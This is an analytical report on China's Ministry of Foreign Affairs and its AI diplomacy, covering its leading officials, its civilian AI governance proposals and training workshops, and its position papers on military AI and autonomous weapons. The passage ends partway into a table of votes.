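# China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Its AI Diplomacy: Leaders and Positions

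## Who speaks for China on AI abroad

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts the country's diplomacy, following policy set by leaders outside the ministry. It staffs embassies, sends delegations to the United Nations and negotiates treaties. Artificial intelligence has been a growing part of this work since about 2021. Chinese diplomats have argued in Geneva for restraint in military AI, offered training courses to developing countries and, in July 2026, helped to found an international AI organization in Shanghai.

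The ministry is open about its subordinate role. The first task in the *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, a list on its website, is to implement the state's diplomatic principles and policies. The second includes advising the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, on strategy. The *Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) 2022 Budget* (2022) describes the first task more bluntly, as carrying out the Central Committee's foreign policy directives. The Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, ranks above the ministry and decides the larger questions. Diplomats can propose and draft policy, and some of it may well originate with them, but the Party makes the final decision.

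Agencies other than the foreign ministry run AI policy within China. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including chatbots. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversee research and industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning. All four sent officials to China's talks with Britain on AI in Beijing in May 2025, according to the foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

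The foreign ministry shares responsibility for AI diplomacy even abroad. Its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side at the first government talks on AI with the United States, in May 2024, with support from the same four bodies, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. By September 2026 the lead had moved to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who headed the Chinese team that discussed AI with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent during trade consultations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

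### Wang Yi and Qin Gang

Wang Yi is foreign minister and also holds two Party posts. He is a member of the Political Bureau (the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials) and director of the Office of the Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, the staff that prepares the commission's business. He therefore helps to frame decisions that his own ministry carries out. Xinhua, the state news agency, chooses among his titles to suit the occasion. *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026), from 13 November, uses only his two Party titles. *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg* (2026), from 3 December, lists him as foreign minister and Political Bureau member.

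Wang's role on AI has been to announce initiatives and signal China's positions. In September 2024 he presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, China's offer to help poorer countries gain the skills and infrastructure to use AI. On 23 October 2026 he told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He was not negotiating with these visitors, but he was speaking publicly about a subject that had come up in the trade officials' talks in New York a month earlier.

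Wang has been minister since 2013, with one gap. Qin Gang, until then ambassador in Washington, replaced him on 30 December 2022, while Wang moved up to the Party office. Qin disappeared from public view in late June 2023, and on 25 July the legislature removed him without giving a reason and reappointed Wang. Catterall (2023) reported that Wang had already covered some of Qin's duties for a month, including a security meeting of the BRICS group of emerging economies in Johannesburg, and that observers did not expect his return to change policy significantly.

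Qin's record on AI is very thin. The only significant document from his seven months in office is the Chinese central government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which he launched in a speech in Beijing that February. It sets out Xi's security programme as 20 areas for cooperation. AI is fifteenth, in a single paragraph between biosecurity and outer space. In that paragraph, China offers more exchange with other countries on AI security and supports "an international mechanism with broad participation" and standards based on wide consensus. The paragraph also refers to two position papers, one on military AI and one on ethics, that China had issued before Qin took office. A position paper sets out a government's views for other governments without binding it. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's general statement of principles, in October 2023,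 after Qin had left office. There is little basis for crediting Qin with an AI policy of his own or for treating his removal as a turning point in China's AI policy.

### Deputy ministers and ambassadors

The minister's deputies give most of the set speeches, and in 2025 Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu gave the main ones. In May he opened a training workshop at Tsinghua University, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025). In July he attended the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in Shanghai, where he called the plan for a global AI cooperation organization a response to the developing countries and invited all states to help prepare it, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). He first greeted the science minister, Yin Hejun, and the mayor of Shanghai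 in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), which suggests that several parts of government were involved in the event. In September he spoke in New York at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

A year later the speaker in Shanghai was Liu Bin, an assistant minister, which is one rank below vice minister. Representatives of around 80 countries and international organizations attended, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). Liu invited countries to join the new body, by then named the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 31 July he watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign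 its founding agreement, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. In September he opened another workshop, at Peking University, with participants from 37 countries, and warned that AI might make "the rich richer and the strong stronger", in the words of Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026). Xi himself gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference in 2026, so the change from a vice minister to an assistant minister did not signal a loss of interest.

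The ambassadors work in forums with different rules. The main forum for weapons in Geneva is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In New York, all 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament. The Assembly's resolutions carry political weight but are generally not legally binding. The Security Council has 15 members and can take binding decisions, which China and the four other permanent members can each veto. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the SIPRI yearbook, describes how the debate on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, so China's diplomats now have to cover it in both cities.

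In Geneva, the ambassador for disarmament affairs speaks for China on AI. Li Song held the post in December 2021, when he presented China's position on military AI to a UN weapons review and asked great powers in particular to "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", as the South China Morning Post reported. Shen Jian, who holds the post now, told a UN meeting on 15 June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and proposed ways to govern it, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

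Zhang Jun represented China at UN headquarters until early 2024 and spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. His successor, Fu Cong, co-chairs a group of countries that promotes cooperation in AI capacity-building with Zambia's ambassador. Fudan University (2026) reported that more than 120 representatives attended the group's meeting on 5 May 2026, where China's vice minister of science, Chen Jiachang, also spoke.

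Fu came to this work from the ministry's Department of Arms Control, which he had run since at least 2020. In January 2022 he told reporters that the five established nuclear powers should widen their talks beyond nuclear weapons to include outer space, missile defense and "even AI" (The Japan Times, 2022). Four years later he was chairing meetings about training and access for developing countries.

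### Sun Xiaobo and the Department of Arms Control

Most of the ministry's AI work, including its civilian diplomacy, comes together in Fu's old department. The department's official functions are arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control, global and regional security, and related treaty talks, and do not include AI. Yet its web pages have a section called *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, with seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025. Only one is specifically about the military. The others include the Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2024 plan that Wang Yi announced.

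Deputy heads of the ministry's Department of Arms Control lead China's delegations to meetings on military AI. Ma Shengkun led the delegation to the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series held outside the UN, Global Times reported. Li Chijiang led the delegation to the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where he spoke of "human-centered" military AI and keeping weapons under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The deputies change fairly often. An archived copy of the ministry's page *The Department of Arms Control* from April 2024 listed Ma and Li as the two deputies. By mid-2025 the ministry listed Li and Wang Daxue, and in late 2026 it listed only Wang.

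Sun Xiaobo was director-general by February 2024 and still held the post on 9 October 2026, when he led the Chinese delegation at the General Assembly's First Committee. He has also been Coordinator for AI Affairs since at least October 2025. The earliest known use of that title is in the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), dated 20 October, the day Sun told participants that AI should not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Five months earlier, he had co-chaired the talks with Britain under the title of director-general only. The coordinator post was probably created between the two events, but this is a guess from two press notices. The ministry does not seem to have announced the post's creation, and officials do not always use all their titles.

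Sun remained director-general of the Department of Arms Control after becoming coordinator for AI affairs. On 24 October 2025, four days after the workshop, he met the head of the nuclear-test-ban organization as director-general, according to the ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025). The title he uses appears to depend on the subject. He is director-general when dealing with nuclear tests and the First Committee, and AI coordinator when dealing with the Shanghai conference, whose press conference he attended in July 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

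No job description for the coordinator has been published, so the best guide to what the post covers is a speech that Sun (2026) gave in Xi'an, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. The UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, was in the audience. Sun supported open-source software and stable supply chains, and opposed a few countries or companies monopolizing AI. He described China's rules for generative AI and noted reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. He also mentioned language models in less common languages and a digital reconstruction of the Library Cave at Dunhuang, with its 60,000 relics. He did not mention military AI. Judging by the speech, the post seems broad and mostly civilian, and its holder explains domestic regulation to foreigners as well as presenting foreign policy.

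The same department already had a coordinator for cyber affairs, who heads an office set up in June 2013 and ranks somewhere between division director and deputy director-general, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Top Cyber Diplomat Pushes Back Against U.S. Cyberattack Accusations*. The article also credits the office with an important part in China's positions on AI. Wang Lei held the coordinator's post in October 2022, according to the ministry notice *MFA Coordinator for Cyber Affairs Wang Lei Paid Courtesy Call*. By November 2024, his title also covered digital affairs, as shown in *Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*. For AI, the ministry instead gave the coordinator's title to the head of the whole department, so AI ranks a step or two above cyber affairs, at least while Sun holds both posts.

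Titles and press notices like these are decent evidence of officials' rank, their assignments and how long they keep them, but poor evidence of who wrote a policy. They don't show whether Sun's department drafted the Global AI Governance Initiative, edited a text from the science ministry or received one from Xi's staff. They also don't show whether officials disagreed, or who prevailed if they did. Li Chijiang is no longer on the list of deputies, but the list alone doesn't show whether he was promoted, moved to a similar post or left.

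The reasons China's AI diplomacy developed among arms-control diplomats can only be inferred. Beijing may see AI first as a matter of power between states, as Fu's remark in 2022 suggests. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, also supports this reading by grouping AI with outer space and cyberspace as a new focus of strategic security. China's AI texts favor the UN as the venue, consensus as the method and no state with a decisive lead, which diplomats trained in arms control would naturally want. But Chinese diplomats ask for much the same on many other subjects, and the Xi'an speech was largely about development and culture. It fits the record at least as well that AI simply went to the people already doing the most similar work. When AI became a diplomatic subject, their department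 already had the weapons talks in Geneva and the cyber office in Beijing.

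## What the civilian proposals say and what has been delivered

China presented its civilian AI proposals to other governments in five main documents between November 2022 and September 2025, none of which is binding on China or anyone else. The earliest is mostly about how governments should regulate AI, and the later ones are increasingly about how developing countries should benefit from it.

### The 2022 ethics paper

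Li Song, then disarmament ambassador, submitted the ethics paper to a CCW meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2022 (Xinhua, 2022). A weapons meeting was an odd place for it, because the paper mostly concerns civilian research and products.

The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) assigns nearly every duty to governments. It calls on them to set up ethics reviews and accountability rules, plan for worst cases and build an early warning system. Governments also "should require" developers to avoid premature use of technologies with serious consequences, check their data for bias, make their algorithms explainable and keep AI under human control. The paper covers users more briefly, calling on governments to ban unlawful or unethical uses and arrange compensation, and on the staff who run a system to understand its limits.

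The paper sets no deadlines, and each government is to move at a pace that suits its stage of development, so a government could do very little and still claim to follow it. China is more pointed in the final part, where it asks governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". Less than six weeks earlier, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

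### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document. Circulation gave the text a UN document number but no endorsement from other members.

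The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains eleven proposals, none with a deadline. Some of its main provisions are clearer than others about who should do what.

| Provision | Who is to act | What they are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights to develop and use AI | All countries hold the right; nobody has the task of securing it | Nothing specific |
| Respect for sovereignty | Suppliers of AI to other countries | Obey the laws of those countries |
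| Human control | Research and development bodies | Keep AI under human control, with no test of what counts as control |
| Testing by level of risk | "We" | Promote a testing system, with no risk levels and no tester |
| No "exclusive groups" | Unnamed countries | Stop forming groups that obstruct others |
| No technology barriers | Unnamed countries and monopolies | Stop disrupting the AI supply chain |
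| Help for developing countries | Nobody ("Efforts should be made") | Cooperate and assist, with no amount |
| UN role | "We" | Support discussions on an international institution to govern AI |

The remaining proposals cover matters such as privacy, bias, ethics review and decision-making by consensus. Several passages repeat the 2022 ethics paper almost word for word but change the grammatical subject. Where the ethics paper says "governments should" establish accountability mechanisms, the 2023 Initiative says "we should". The Initiative also calls on developers to keep AI under human control, whereas the ethics paper called on governments to require this of them. The Initiative covers more subjects than the ethics paper but makes governments responsible for less.

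Three provisions respond to US export controls by calling for equal rights for countries of any "social system", opposing exclusive groups, and opposing "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The text doesn't name the United States, but Chinese leaders have since made similar complaints, clearly referring to American policy. In July 2026 Xi objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reported the remark in the context of US curbs on China's access to technology. Premier Li Qiang warned in November against a "digital iron curtain", according to Tao and Yin's *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026).

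The provisions on human control, risk testing and traceability concern safety, as does the call to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals. They would be hard to object to but also hard to enforce. China wants AI that developers can monitor and trace, but also wants AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. The text does not address the tension between these aims, which arises because a developer has little control over a model once anyone can download and alter it.

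The ministry's emphasis on the day is some guide to its priorities. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) lists risk testing and opposition to exclusive groups among the "core components" but omits the requirement of human control.

### Resolution 78/311

China next sought agreement from other UN members. The United States had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China had joined the sponsors "at the last minute" (Bloomberg, 2024). China submitted its own draft in June. *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (UN General Assembly, 2024) lists Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan among the early sponsors. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 1 July, by which time it had more than 140 sponsors and American support,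 according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024).

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers only non-military AI. The Assembly encourages governments, especially richer ones, to offer training, technical help, research partnerships and financing, but does not specify an amount. The only task with a date was the Secretary-General's report on developing countries' difficulties, due two sessions later and to be prepared within existing resources.

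The consensus text is milder toward Washington than the Initiative and firmer on rights. It omits the Initiative's references to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and it repeatedly mentions human rights, a phrase absent from the Initiative. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", which protects companies from being forced to hand over their technology. The Assembly also noted the risks of open-source software alongside its benefits. These changes were probably needed to reach consensus.

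The adopted text reflects the dispute over export controls in only one place, a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, thanked the United States for its positive role, then attacked a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said that, in China's view, such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

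### The 2024 plan and its successors

Wang Yi announced the 2024 Capacity-Building Plan on 25 September, at a UN meeting that China hosted with Zambia. It has five aims: to connect digital infrastructure, apply AI in industry, train people, improve the security and diversity of data, and keep AI safe and controllable. The law scholar Backer (2025), in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, reprints the full text, with ten actions by which China would pursue them:

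1. Build AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries.
2. Develop AI models together and apply them to poverty reduction, health care, farming, education and manufacturing.
3. Use AI for green development, climate policy and biodiversity.
4. Set up an international platform for capacity-building, and build open-source communities with Chinese companies.
5. Hold short and medium-term training programs and share teaching materials.
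6. Hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.
7. Spread knowledge of AI among the public, with particular attention to the rights of women and children.
8. Develop language and data resources, and counter discrimination.
9. Improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of the world's data.
10. Exchange policies and methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

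Eight of the ten items begin "China is ready to", which is an offer to talk. The government says it "will" do something only in the two training items. The plan has no budget, and only the workshops have a number and a date.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, issued at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, is broader and has 13 points. New elements include energy and water standards for AI, a common standard for computing power, and a push for public services to adopt reliable AI first. On safety, China proposes sharing information about threats, preparing for emergencies and creating platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. These proposals are more practical than anything in the Initiative, though China assigns none of them to a particular body. China also supports two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global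 dialogue on AI. It wants an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, a qualifier that leaves it some of the discretion over security that it criticizes in American policy.

Two months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025). It consists of five "campaigns" that China invites other countries to run at home, covering public well-being, science, industry, culture and talent. Its suggestions include telemedicine for remote regions and digital restoration of cultural treasures. It has no campaign on safety and does not mention human control.

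Other Chinese ministries have since taken up both themes. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission issued a plan for deeper AI Plus cooperation, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The industry ministry helped guide a new action plan on AI ethics that month, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

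### Workshops held and places promised

The promise of ten workshops and seminars is difficult to check, though easier than the others. The first workshop came before the plan. China and the UN held it in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, with representatives of nearly 40 countries, according to the Philippine News Agency's *UN chief calls for bridging AI gap, warns of 'uneven' risks* (2024). It is the best documented of the series, since UN Geneva's *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024) also records that Secretary-General António Guterres addressed it.

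The evidence for the later workshops comes from the Chinese government and state media. The second workshop brought 37 representatives from 35 developing countries to Tsinghua University in Beijing from 12 to 17 May 2025, according to *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025). The third opened in Shanghai on 20 October 2025 with participants from 20 countries, according to *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025). It lasted six days and included cultural activities and visits to robotics centers, universities and medical institutions. There is little reason to doubt that these events took place, because the reports name foreign officials who attended. The Peking University workshop followed from 7 to 12 September 2026.

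That makes three workshops by the end of 2025, or two if only those after the announcement count. However, China promised "workshops and seminars", so other courses could make up the difference. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2025) counted two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with over 180 participants. He spoke on 6 May, six days before the Tsinghua workshop opened, so either he included an event that had not begun or there had been an earlier one in Beijing. A year later, in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) counted three workshops and "nearly 200 representatives". Adding the autumn workshop to the 2025 total should give about 200, but only if that total already included the Tsinghua participants.

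China released a progress report on the plan in October 2026. When asked about it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun talked about developing countries' voice and China's respect for "digital sovereignty". His remarks in Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) include no count of workshops. Based on public evidence, China delivered some of the training it promised, but nobody outside the government can confirm that all ten events took place.

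The Group of Friends, which Wang proposed in the same speech as the plan, now exists. It first met in New York on 3 December 2024, for over three hours, according to the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). More than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. More than 70 countries attended an event in May 2025, as the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reported. In May 2026, attendance was just over 50 countries and international organizations, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). The drop may mean little, since launches usually attract high attendance, and attending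 doesn't make a government a member. By May 2026, Fu said, the group had held four open meetings and sent UN members a questionnaire about what they wanted from it.

Fu also announced a regional workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific, to be held with the UN's economic and social affairs department in Zhejiang province at the end of May 2026. A Fudan University researcher, writing for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026), mentions additional courses that year for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries. Even if all of these went ahead, they came too late for the 2025 deadline.

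Xi raised the target on 17 July 2026, when he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. That is an average of 1,000 a year, compared with the roughly 200 people Fu counted at three workshops since September 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi also offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. Both are still pledges. The ministry's summary of the speech doesn't break down the 5,000 places by length or subject, and a one-week seminar provides much less training than a year of engineering study.

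The plan's other actions, on laboratories, models and data, are even harder to assess. The planning commission has published collections of AI cooperation projects for three years running, the latest with ten cases. Because the government selects its own successes, the collections can show that projects exist, but not how many failed or how much of the plan the published projects cover.

### Criticism, and the case for the offer

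The texts are vague, which is the most obvious criticism of them. Vagueness is normal in this kind of diplomacy, and resolution 78/311 is not much more exact. But that is a weaker excuse for the 2024 plan, in which China was describing its own future conduct and could have given budgets and dates.

Critics also see commercial and political interests behind the proposals. Backer argues that the 2024 plan puts China at the core of an international system that works through the UN, and compares the 2025 plan's infrastructure model to the Belt and Road. The commercial interests are clear from the plans themselves, since the 2024 plan offers cooperation on AI supply chains and the 2025 plan proposes events to match the industry's buyers and sellers. A country that builds its data centers with Chinese equipment, to standards China helped to write, may find it expensive to change supplier later.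 The equipment can still be useful to that country, and other governments' aid often helps their exporters too.

The political criticism concerns what China means by the terms it favors. *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*, published by Lingua Sinica, a site that follows Chinese influence abroad, describes "fairness" and "multilateralism" as terms China uses to promote state-centered rules over norms that emphasize individual rights. It also says that when the Party speaks of "friendship", it generally expects the friend to accommodate China's core interests.

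"Sovereignty" is the most serious case. Under the Initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should "strictly abide by" that country's laws. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, so a foreign chatbot that followed the principle in China would have to censor its answers. The principle sets no limit on what local law may demand, although most governments expect foreign companies to obey local law, and it would also oblige a Chinese company to follow European privacy rules. The Initiative also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in other countries' "social order", but defines neither term. A government could easily use this against a model that gave accurate answers about its prisons. Guo uses "digital sovereignty" in a more attractive sense, a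 country's right to the basic means of developing AI independently, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Defenders of the proposals reply that developing countries asked for this help. The need is real. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. A United Nations report on AI capacity-building warned that countries without it risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, welcomed resolution 78/311, especially its support for open models, but warned that unequal resources and conflicting national interests would hamper it. Correa directs the South Centre, a developing-country research body whose members include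 China.

Participants have praised China's speed. Ahmed Saleh, of Egypt's foreign ministry, said at the October 2025 workshop that holding three workshops in little over a year was "remarkably fast" and "not just talk". He was a guest speaking to his hosts' media, so his praise should be discounted somewhat, but he had also been to China that May and chose to come back. Such officials want much more than a week of lectures and visits. At the September 2026 workshop they asked for talent, infrastructure, AI models and expertise in governance, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026). Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), from Zambia's Mission to the UN.

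Support for the resolution is good evidence of demand for training and access. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, put the final number of sponsors at 143 and took it as a sign of the Global South's "ardent hope" to take part in AI. The sponsorships are much weaker evidence of support for China's political program, because sponsoring a non-binding text requires almost nothing of a government. The American resolution in March also had 123 co-sponsors. The text that the 143 governments sponsored also calls for respect for human rights and never mentions sovereignty.

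## Military AI: the position papers against the votes and signatures

China's papers on military AI, like its civilian proposals, call for restraint without setting deadlines. But on military AI, China has also had to respond to texts written by other governments, and those responses show more about its position than its own drafts do. It has voted at the UN, signed or refused summit declarations, and joined consensus in Geneva.

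### The 2021 position paper

Ambassador Li Song presented China's first paper on military AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. It asks all countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also asks that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war.

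China's most concrete demands are that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that governments make efforts to ensure people can suspend them at any time. It holds that humans remain responsible, so countries should train operators and hold people to account. It also asks for regulation by tier and category, and for measures against the spread of military AI.

In the paper, China does not ask for a ban on any weapon, define human control, or mention autonomous weapons as a class. A government could satisfy the paper on human control either by having an officer approve every attack or by only giving an operator an off switch. China looks forward to "a universal international regime" but does not say what it would contain.

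Two weeks later, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" because it did nothing to restrict machines that choose their own targets and fire on them. It is true that the paper didn't restrict them, but "gibberish" is a little harsh, since an off switch and trained operators are worth having. The article also quotes the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought Beijing wanted to look responsible and perhaps feared that it could not catch up. If she was right, the appeal against "absolute military advantage" was convenient for China, because a country that is behind gives up the least by such restraint.

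### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China came closer to proposing a ban the following summer. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's group of government experts, suggested prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

A loitering munition shows how they work. It is a drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose one such drone recognizes tanks, picks one and attacks without asking permission, but an operator can call it back until the last moment.

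| Characteristic | China's wording | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | Yes |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | Probably not, since the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | No |
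| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, if it reliably attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | Learns from its environment and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | No, if its software stays fixed in flight |

China introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which leaves room for more characteristics. However, the proposed ban covers only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The munition definitely has one of them, so it falls outside the ban.

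A weapon with a recall function would probably count as acceptable. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law. The recall function meets the suspension requirement, but China does not settle whether the power to stop an attack amounts to human control or whether someone has to approve the target. It also leaves each country to choose its own regulations for acceptable weapons.

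If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the munition, which continues to search for tanks. It then has the first and third characteristics and arguably the second, but it still does not attack everything it sees or learn new behavior. The ban would therefore not cover it, but it would no longer fit the description of an acceptable weapon either. Jamming is common enough in war for this gap between China's two categories to matter.

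The main criticism of the criteria is that they would prohibit almost nothing. A weapon that kills regardless of its target already violates humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop, attacked indiscriminately and changed in ways they did not expect. A manufacturer could also exempt a weapon from the ban by adding a working self-destruct command. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much broader prohibitions, covering autonomous weapons that target people and, separately, those whose behavior users cannot predict, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). For the ICRC, unpredictability would be enough for a ban without the other four characteristics.

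There is still a reasonable case for starting narrowly. China argued that much of the technology also has civilian uses, so a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. It also pointed out that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone, for example, does not kill anyone, and that general bans could weaken legitimate defense. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a definition that covered weapons major armies already use would probably fail. China's model was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited one kind of weapon before armies had used it. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons could likewise establish a principle that governments later extend.

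This argument works better for an opening offer than for a final position. China invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, which suggests it expected some bargaining. But if governments adopted the five criteria unchanged, most of the weapons in dispute would remain under national rules, and they might claim to have solved the problem.

### From a ban to "when the conditions are mature"

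China's more recent statements are less specific. In April 2025 it sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239, which had invited governments to submit them. That October, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) listed three principles for military AI: countries should be prudent and use "agile governance", should keep AI human-centered and use it for good, and should make rules multilaterally.

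The Chinese delegation addressed autonomous weapons directly in another speech to the same committee. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said governments should first agree on a working description of the weapons and the scope of the rules. A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible" but did not mention a binding instrument.

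None of these three texts from late 2025 repeats the five characteristics that China had used earlier to describe a weapon it would help to ban. China now supported a treaty when conditions were mature, but did not explain how anyone would know that they were.

Shen raised the issue of human control again in June 2026, when he told a UN meeting on military AI that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University. He wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role" and governments to build a consensus-based framework with universal participation. Universal participation would include the countries with the most advanced weapons, but consensus would give each of them a veto.

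### Votes and summit declarations

The table lists the main occasions when China's choice is clear. The votes were held in the General Assembly's First Committee, and the figures are the numbers in favor, against and abstaining.

| Date | Text | Result | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | More than 60 countries joined | Joined |
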